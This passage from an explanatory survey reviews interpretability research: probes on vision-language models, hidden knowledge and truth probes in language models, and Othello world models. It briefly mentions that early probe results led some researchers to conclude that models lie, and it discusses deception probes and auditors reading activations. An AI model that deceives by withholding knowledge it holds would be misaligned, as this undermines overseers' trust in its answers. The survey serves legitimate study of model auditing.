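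Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking and QVQ, which reason at length before answering, did no better than models that don't. All of these models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Probing each part

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where in the model the answer gets lost. They trained linear probes on the output of the encoder, the connector and the language model, and compared the probes with the model's written answers. As a control, they trained probes on shuffled labels. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

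| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language model probe | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 7% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 7% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds, the information gets through the connector, but the probe can hardly find it in the language model's output. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the joined model's training included too few examples linking pictures of breeds to their names, since only 0.17% of the examples were about dog breeds. A larger language model helps somewhat. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of breeds correctly with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, still well below the 86.9% scored by the larger version's connector probe.

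Some models fail at a later point. For common objects in photographs, a probe on InstructBLIP's output was right 95.0% of the time, but the model's written answers were right only 70.0% of the time, so the information was still present at the end of the model but did not always reach the text.

The pattern reverses for spatial relations, where written answers are more accurate than the encoder probe. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while the encoder probe scored 50.5%. A language model without the pictures scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so LLaVA-1.5 must have got the extra information from the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder loses this information therefore cannot be the full explanation. The probe may have missed the information because it averaged activations over all patches, which blurs where things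 are.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested three models on scatter plots with 1 to 16 colored shapes. All three counted correctly when there was one shape and never when there were 16. Yet linear probes on the encoders recovered each shape's coordinates with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of coordinates absent from the probes' training data. Probe accuracy was lower within the language models, falling sharply for LLaVA-OneVision but staying fairly high for InternVL3, which also answered the most questions correctly.

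The researchers gave the models the true coordinates as text to test whether reading the plot was the obstacle. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision then did much better on tasks such as finding the distance between two points, so they could do much of the arithmetic once they had the right numbers. But the coordinates made the models worse at judging correlations and other overall patterns in plots with 16 to 128 points. Misreading individual points therefore explains only some of the errors.

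### A blue banana called yellow

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten vision-language models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" may not have encoded the color, or it may have encoded blue but given the answer that text about bananas makes likely (the "language prior").

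To measure how strongly a model encoded the color, they compared its activations for the blue banana with those for an ordinary one:

encoding strength = ‖*h*(blue banana) − *h*(yellow banana)‖

They then divided the average strength for pictures the model got right by the average for those it got wrong. If weak encoding caused the errors, this ratio should be well above 1, but it ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the lowest ratio, the average distance was 26.6 for correct answers and 32.9 for wrong ones, so changing the color affected its activations more when it answered incorrectly.

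This distance reflects every difference between the two pictures, so the researchers also trained linear probes. The probes' AUC was above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was about the same whether the model answered correctly or not. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. The probes may have relied partly on features that merely accompany the unusual colors.

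Across seven models, the final logit margin between "blue" and "yellow" predicted the success rate much better than encoding strength did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.20. But this is close to true by definition, because the researchers counted an answer as correct when "blue" scored higher than "yellow".

They next patched activations from the run on the ordinary picture into the run on the altered picture. They did this at one layer in each of nine models, with 100 pictures per model.

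| Tokens whose activations they copied | Answers that changed from the pictured color to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token only | 0–1% |
| Text tokens | 0–2% |
| Image tokens | 51–84% |
| All tokens | 60–84% |

At this layer, the color information that affects the answer is in the image tokens. Replacing the last token's activation has little effect on the answer because later layers can still get the color from the image tokens. An auditor who patched only the last token, as is common with language models, could wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't affect the answer.

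However, the experiment does not explain the wrong answers. The copied activations came from ordinary pictures, so they could push answers only toward the usual color. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that none of the 900 answers changed in the other direction, but the design made such changes very unlikely.

The steering experiment is more relevant to the errors. Adding the average difference in activations between altered and ordinary pictures at one layer raised accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Strengthening or weakening selected features of a sparse autoencoder raised it by at most 3.8 points. The 3.8-point gain was for InternVL2, where this second method corrected 14 of about 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones. Most of the errors therefore remain unexplained.

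InternVL2's accuracy before steering was 83.6% on 293 of the pictures, but its success rate on the full set was 58% in the earlier experiments. Such a large difference suggests that the experiments scored or prompted the model differently, so some of the "failures" in the comparison of encoding strength may have been correct by the steering experiment's standard.

### Does the information reach the answer?

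A second explanation is that information from the image never reaches the point where the model chooses its answer. Zhang (2026) argues for this in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, after blurring the part of each image that the question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, the blur left next-token probabilities almost unchanged for 40–97% of the questions.

On 83 of these questions, linear probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred from clear pictures with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most probable answer changed only 2–11% of the time. Zhang takes this as a sign that the information is present but does not reach the output.

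The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because the probe detects blur, not the answer. A model that can still recognize a blurred dog should keep answering "dog". Zhang also chose the 83 questions because one of the models, Qwen3-VL, had hardly reacted to the blur, so a low rate of changed answers is unsurprising. And the two percentages have different baselines, since a probe would be right half the time by chance.

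Low sensitivity also doesn't reliably indicate a mistake. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on the least sensitive fifth of questions and zero on the most sensitive fifth. On another, it was 15% on the least sensitive questions and 25% on the most sensitive.

### Can a connector translate images into text?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, offer a third explanation, which is that image and text activations are organized too differently for a connector to translate between them. Let *v*ᵢ be the average image activation for concept *i* and *w*ᵢ its text activation. A linear connector that turns every *v*ᵢ into the matching *w*ᵢ exists only if, for every choice of numbers *a*ᵢ,

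Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = 0 implies Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 0

For example, if the image activation for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", the same must hold for the text activations. The researchers tested such relations with analogies. For "king is to queen as man is to woman", they computed queen − king + man and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. Text models succeeded on more than 75% of analogies and vision models on fewer than 45%.

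Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map exists between image and text features. Relations that hold in text but not in images do rule out an exact map from text to images, but a connector maps images to text. Ruling out an exact map in that direction would require relations that hold in images but not in text.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose encoder had never been trained on captions, and removed pictures and text about certain concepts, such as zebras and pizzas, from the data used to connect the encoder to the language model. The encoder could classify these objects, and the language model could answer questions about them. Yet the combined model named them in only 21.5% of pictures, compared with 87.3% when the data included them. It described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", so information about the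 stripes reached the language model even though it named the wrong animal.

This shows that a model can fail to name something that both its parts represent, and that examples pairing pictures with text largely solve the problem for the concepts they cover, which fits the dog-breed result. Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders and found that the models whose image activations were structured more like text did better on BlindTest and three other benchmarks. They call most of their evidence circumstantial, because the encoders may differ in other ways that affect the scores.

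### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results from removing the picture and from probing the last token, where the model chooses its answer.

| Explanation for a wrong answer | After removing the picture | Probe at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| The language prior outweighs the picture | The same wrong answer | Finds the right answer |
| The information never reaches the answer | The same wrong answer | Fails |
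| The model misinterprets the image activations | The wrong answer may change | May find the right answer |

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*. They asked where one object was relative to another, then replaced the picture with a plain gray one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Direction | Probe at the last token | Answer with the picture | Answer with a gray picture |
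|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The model uses the picture to tell left from right. For "above or below", its accuracy is the same with or without the picture, because it tends to answer "above". For "in front or behind", its accuracy is below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so the picture leads it to the wrong answer. Misinterpretation of the picture can explain that error, but a language prior cannot. The same broad pattern appeared across the 14 models in the study.

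The results for "above or below" also show that an accuracy gain from steering can be mistaken for recovered visual knowledge. Strengthening the direction associated with the answer raised accuracy from 59% to 79%, but it raised accuracy by almost as much with the gray picture (19 percentage points, compared with 21).

Liao and colleagues conclude that the 94.1% probe score reflects the model's default rather than the picture. A constant preference for "above" could not produce that score, though the objects named in the question might provide clues. Running the probe with gray pictures would show whether they do. A score still near 94% would mean that the probe relies on the question, while a much lower score would mean that information from the picture had reached the last token without affecting the answer.

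No single explanation accounts for all the failures. The language prior is a natural explanation for the blue banana and for GPT-5's tendency to call edited illusions "the same". Sun and colleagues list it as one of five possible causes, along with low image resolution and training that does not teach models to change an answer when the picture changes. But the language prior cannot easily explain errors about circles or scatter plots, which have no usual answer. Misalignment explains the unnamed zebra better than the banana, because most of the models gave the pictured color in more than three quarters of cases and so could translate colors into words.

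### What the probe may be adding

Some of the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's may arise because the probe does part of the computation itself. Suppose an encoder records the horizontal positions of the right edge of one circle, *x*₁, and the left edge of the circle to its right, *x*₂. The circles overlap if *x*₂ − *x*₁ is negative. A linear probe trained on labeled pictures can learn this subtraction even if nothing in the encoder represents overlap. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model computed the answer and failed to report it.

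The result also depends on where the researcher reads the activations. In Liao and colleagues' study, probes on the average of the image tokens scored only 59–67%, compared with 77–94% at the last token. A researcher who used only the average would have concluded that the model had little information about direction.

A fairer comparison would also train the language model on the task. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their three models on up to 100,000 questions about scatter plots, which raised accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%. Lack of training therefore accounts for a good part of the original gap. The remaining errors are better evidence that the language model has trouble using the encoder's information, although the questions, unlike the position probes, also required counting and arithmetic.

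## Do language models hold knowledge that they do not express?

Many researchers claim that language models hold knowledge they do not express. Their evidence is usually a probe that finds the right answer in a model's activations when the model's answer is wrong. If the claim is correct, an auditor with access to activations could recover facts missing from the model's answers. But a model also scores every possible answer, and researchers disagree about how much of the probe's advantage would remain if they compared it with those scores instead of with the final answer.

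### Probes that disagree with answers

A truth probe is a linear probe trained on a model's activations for statements labeled true or false. Early studies found that such probes were often more accurate than the models' outputs, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. But in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Kevin Liu and colleagues found that in many of these cases the probes did better mainly because their confidence on uncertain statements matched their accuracy more closely, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. In other cases, probes and outputs were right about different statements, so combining them improved accuracy.

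In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues made the stronger claim that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. They based this on probes trained on the activations at the words that state the answer. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had generated to the same question.

A probe could predict a model's errors well by detecting uncertainty, even if the model does not encode the right answer. Activations may reflect how uncertain the model is, and uncertain answers are more often wrong.

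### A definition of hidden knowledge

To avoid this problem, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare different answers to the same question. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If *S* is a rule that uses the model to score answers, then

K = share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which *S* scores the right answer higher

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

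One of the researchers' questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three ways of scoring answers with Gemma-2-9B. For the middle column, the researchers showed the model each answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
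|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. The model would usually answer "BMW", which is wrong, but the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

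The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer right or wrong. The linear probe had a higher K than the best of three external scores for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to raising K from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

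For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of six answers puts the right one first one time in six. But the probe's training examples of right answers were ones the models gave readily, which should have made it less likely to rank an answer they never gave first.

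The practical gain from the probe was small. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the one with the highest probability gave 22.3%. Accuracy with the probe would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Do truth probes detect truth?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two well-known kinds of truth probe on negated statements, and both generalized poorly. They also argue that a truth probe may track another property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as being widely believed. As with the probes for restaurant reviews, a high score on more examples of the same kind cannot rule this out.

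*Truth Is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) partly addresses the problem with negation. It reports that true and false statements differ along two directions, one that works the same way for all statements and one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why a probe could then fail.

| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Probe trained without negations | Probe trained with negations |
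|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In statements without negations, both directions predict truth equally well. A probe trained only on these statements gives the two directions equal weight and adds their values. Negation reverses the sign of one value, so the two cancel and the probe scores 0 for every negated statement. Training on both kinds of statement leads the probe to give the reversing direction no weight. A probe's failure on negated statements can therefore come from its training data, even if the model represents truth linearly.

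To separate truth from popular belief in the same way, researchers would need to include common misconceptions in the training data.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) uses an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no truth probe can be right about everything. The sentence "The probe labels this sentence false" is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false, so the probe is wrong either way. An auditor rarely needs to classify such sentences, so negations and misconceptions matter more in practice.

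A probe that detects truth reliably may still pick up information that has little effect on the model's answers, as Tiwari and colleagues found when they broke one down into features. A truth probe also differs from a deception probe, which would have to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

### A model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined where a right answer gets lost between a model's activations and its output. They used questions with one-word answers, so that the length or style of an answer could not reveal whether it was right. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, whether a possible conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in 600 cases and did not follow in another 600 because of a small change to it, such as an added negation or two swapped nouns.

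The model answered "YES" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The items came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure that was not in its training data.

Part of this success had little to do with logic. In 527 of the 600 invalid items, the change turned an affirmative conclusion into a negative one or the reverse, which can make a sentence implausible on its own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing remained. But when the change only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the probe mostly detected whether the conclusion followed.

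Plausibility is a likely confound in such studies. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that validity and plausibility have similar directions in models' activations, and that steering a model along one direction changes its judgments about the other property. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) is designed so that negation does not reveal whether an argument is valid. Its 10,720 arguments are built on rules of the form "if A, then B". Half of the arguments are valid when B is affirmative, and half are valid when B is negative.

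### How a threshold can hide a right answer

Villuri and colleagues then measured the logit margin, the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". Computing the margin requires no training and no access to activations, yet it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Most of the information the probe detected was therefore already in the model's output scores. The model resembles the imaginary model described earlier, which always answered "is" but gave higher margins to plural sentences.

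All 1,200 margins were positive, so the model never answered "NO". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the answer switches. For example, four made-up margins with an average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.63 would have the same offset, since 2.9/0.63 is about 4.6.

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.9 | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.7 | YES | 0.8 | YES |
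| Valid | 3.3 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.4 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.1 | YES | −0.8 | NO |

Subtracting one number from every margin corrects many of the answers without changing the order of the margins. The correction cannot be perfect, because the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. The researchers chose the number using 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The number was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

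An accuracy of 81% is about the best that any threshold could achieve here. The average margins of the valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. If the margins in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(1.72/√2) ≈ 0.89

best accuracy = Φ(1.72/2) ≈ 0.81

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below *z*. Both results match the measured ones.

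Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as subtracting the number. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mainly moved the margins toward the threshold and did little to help the model tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any change of threshold could have achieved.

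The offset also explains why small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

The bias toward "YES" does not seem to come from training models to please their users. The version of Qwen3-0.6B without that training also answered "YES" almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations.

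The margin is itself a linear readout of the model's activations. It equals *u* · *h*, where *h* is the final activation and *u* is the difference between the output weights for "YES" and "NO". A trained linear probe can do better only by using a different direction, layer or position. In the smallest model, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the best probe direction did. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the two did equally well.

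### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison between margin and probe to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a different threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to activations |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

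On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed remainder.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy after correcting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks from 0.076 to about 0.01 in the larger models. Of the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the probe got 52 right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it missed about 30 items that the model had answered correctly. Using the probe's answers instead of the model's would therefore have gained about 22 correct answers out of 1,200.

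The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the middle model's for a different reason. In 113 cases, its answer contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Its margins still gave the right answer in most cases, so here too a researcher could improve on the written answers without using the model's activations.

The researchers built a maze task to check that the method does not find hidden knowledge where there is none. The model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judges whether a stated final position is correct. Each wrong position is the correct one for another path, so the position alone provides no clue, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered "YES" every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. The method correctly found almost no hidden knowledge,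 because the model could not follow paths of that length without writing out its steps.

For paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. The margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, compared with more than 80% on the logic task. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but their results on short paths show that this depends on the task.

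The three diagnoses also do not cover some failures. When "A" and "B" replaced the words for yes and no, the AUC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, and moving the threshold cannot fix a reversed ranking.

### When the model writes freely

Most earlier evidence comes from models that write their own answers instead of judging one. To test this setting, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions. They then tried to predict which were correct, once with probes and once with ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

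| How the researchers labeled answers as correct | AUC of ten text features | AUC of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| By matching keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| By two language models acting as judges (strict standard) | 0.947 | 0.818 |

The text features matched or beat the probes because these models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion. The probes may have detected the same flaws, which are visible to any reader. Keyword matching also made the labels depend partly on visible features of the text, so a probe could predict the labels from activations that encode those features, without detecting whether the answer was correct.

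This result does not overturn the earlier findings. Gekhman and colleagues compared short names given in reply to the same question, so incomplete sentences were probably not a major clue. A single threshold offset cannot explain the gap they found either, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. But biases toward particular answers could explain part of it. For example, a model may give "BMW" a high probability simply because the name is common.

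The comparison also favored the probe because it was trained on labeled answers and the three external scores were not. A fairer test would train a classifier on the external scores with the same labels. The paper's definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, including one from a classifier that corrects for common names.

Villuri and colleagues used only two artificial tasks, both in English, and tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. They also did not intervene on the activations, so they did not show that the models use the information the probes detected.

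The logit margin also requires a question with known answer words, so it cannot reveal information that nobody has thought to ask about. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that language models have a limited set of representations available for verbal report, and that a much larger amount of their processing is not available for it. They found concepts in a model's intermediate reasoning that did not appear in its output. A small gap between probe and margin on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of how much unexpressed information a model holds.

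### Decodable values behind wrong answers

A threshold offset is a less plausible explanation when there are many possible answers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues gave models prompts that assign "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, then ask for the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the competing value 12 times. Each prompt had about 50 candidate words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

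With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right value 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it gave another candidate word, and in the rest it gave something else, such as punctuation. The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer to find the right value, then tested it on the errors where the model gave another candidate word.

| Task | Filler | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-candidate errors |
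|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of several values of one key | 256 tokens | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of several values of one key | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The probe did far better than guessing in all four settings, but 74% was its best result. In the other three settings, it failed to find the right value in most of the errors.

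Karim and colleagues describe the gap with a ratio they call routing efficiency:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the right value, H is the activation and Y is the candidate the model scores highest. The ratio is at most 1 because the model computes its choice from the activation. If a probe's predictions carry more information about the right value than the model's choice does, the model is not using all the information in the activation.

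However, the probe may have had an easier task than the model. In the published examples, the question is always about the first value. If this is true of every prompt, the probe only has to recover the first value, while the model also has to identify which value the question asks for. Asking about KEY1 in some prompts and KEY2 in others would separate these abilities.

The study also lacks a direct equivalent of the logit-margin baseline. The model may have given the right value its second-highest score in many of these cases, in which case an auditor could find it among the top candidates without using activations. Moving one fixed threshold would not correct the errors, because the competing word changes from prompt to prompt.

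Unlike Villuri and colleagues, Karim and colleagues intervened in the model, copying activations from runs with random filler into runs where the filler repeated the competing value. Copying the output of some late attention layers increased the correct value's lead over the competing value, but no single component restored more than 36% of the lead lost because of the repetition. Several parts of the network therefore seem to contribute to the error.

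Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the value appears close to the question. But the reminders supply the answer again, so this result does not show that the original value was still available in the activations.

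### Logical validity in a larger model

The offset reported by Villuri and colleagues disappeared in the larger Qwen3 models, but a model of that size can still be biased toward one answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on chains of relations such as "in front of" and "behind", using pairs of equivalent questions. For some relations, the model answered "yes" almost every time, while the best linear probe had an AUC of 1.00 on the original questions and 0.92 to 1.00 on the equivalent ones. Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a dissociation between models' representations of logical validity and their behavior.

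The study of Qwen3.5-9B used activation patching on cases where the model answered two equivalent questions differently. Copying late activations from the original question into the run on the equivalent question often restored the original answer. This shows that late activations affect the answer, but they may already contain the model's choice, so the result does not show where the error began. Copying activations from earlier layers, or only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, would better test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

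## Can a model predict correctly without the rules that generate its data?

Language models sometimes answer wrongly even when a probe can find the right answer in their activations. A model might also predict correctly almost every time without learning the rules that generate its data. Researchers study this possibility with board games and planetary orbits because they know the rules of these systems exactly.

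### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the positions and colors of the discs.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorized games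 cannot explain the result.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for probes on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that this nonlinear probe itself computed the board. The poor result on the untrained network makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since training may have put the moves into a form that was easier for the probe to use.

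*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that linear probes identify nearly every square when the discs are labeled "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. If the activations contain *m* and *t* as separate numbers, a linear probe can read "mine" from *m* but can't read the color, as in the earlier example of grammatical number stored in two entries. The linear probes for black and white scored close to 75%, which is about what a probe would score if it recognized every empty square and guessed the color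 of every disc, since about half the squares are empty in an average position.

However, a high score for "mine" and "yours" does not require much computation. Accuracy was already 90.9% after the first layer, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. Knowing who placed each disc gives the right answer for every disc that nobody has since captured, which may explain much of this accuracy.

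### Editing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square differently. If the model uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move among the top predictions and each legal move missing from them.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
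|---|---|---|
| Change a disc, using the nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc, by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, by adding an "empty" direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The last two rows come from Nanda and colleagues. Steering can produce a behavior through a direction that a model normally ignores, but these edits changed the predicted moves to match a specific new board. The edits also worked on unreachable boards, which counts against memorization because no game in the training data could have led to them.

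In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on two versions of Othello at once, such as the ordinary game and one in which trapped discs disappear. When they edited a model's representation of the board in one version, directions found for the other version worked nearly as well as directions found for the same version. Each model therefore seems to use one representation of the board for both games, even though the rules differ.

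The completion test, the probes and the interventions support the claim that Othello models represent the board, but they don't test whether a model would use this representation in a new task.

### A test of how a model extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a transfer test for this purpose. They fine-tune a model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, which in Othello is the board. They then check whether the model's predictions for other inputs also depend only on the state, using two measures:

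- same-state score: how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction
- different-state score: how often two inputs with different states get different predictions

Suppose lists of moves *a* and *b* lead to board 1, while *c* and *d* lead to board 2. The right answer is 0 for board 1 and 1 for board 2. The table shows three ways a model might extrapolate after fine-tuning.

| What the predictions depend on | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Same-state score | Different-state score |
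|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/2 | 4/4 |
| Nothing (always 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 | 0/4 |
| The last move, which *a* shares with *c* and *b* with *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0/2 | 2/4 |

A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect same-state score, so the test needs both measures. In the real test, Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 sets of random answers. Two different boards then share the same right answer half the time, so even a perfect model would often give them the same prediction. They rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

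They applied the test to several kinds of network that had learned to predict Othello moves, and to untrained versions of the same networks. They also trained the networks on ordinary new tasks, such as judging whether black or white has more discs.

| Network | Same-state score | Different-state score | Accuracy on "who has more discs?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
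| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.653 | 0.694 | 97.0% |

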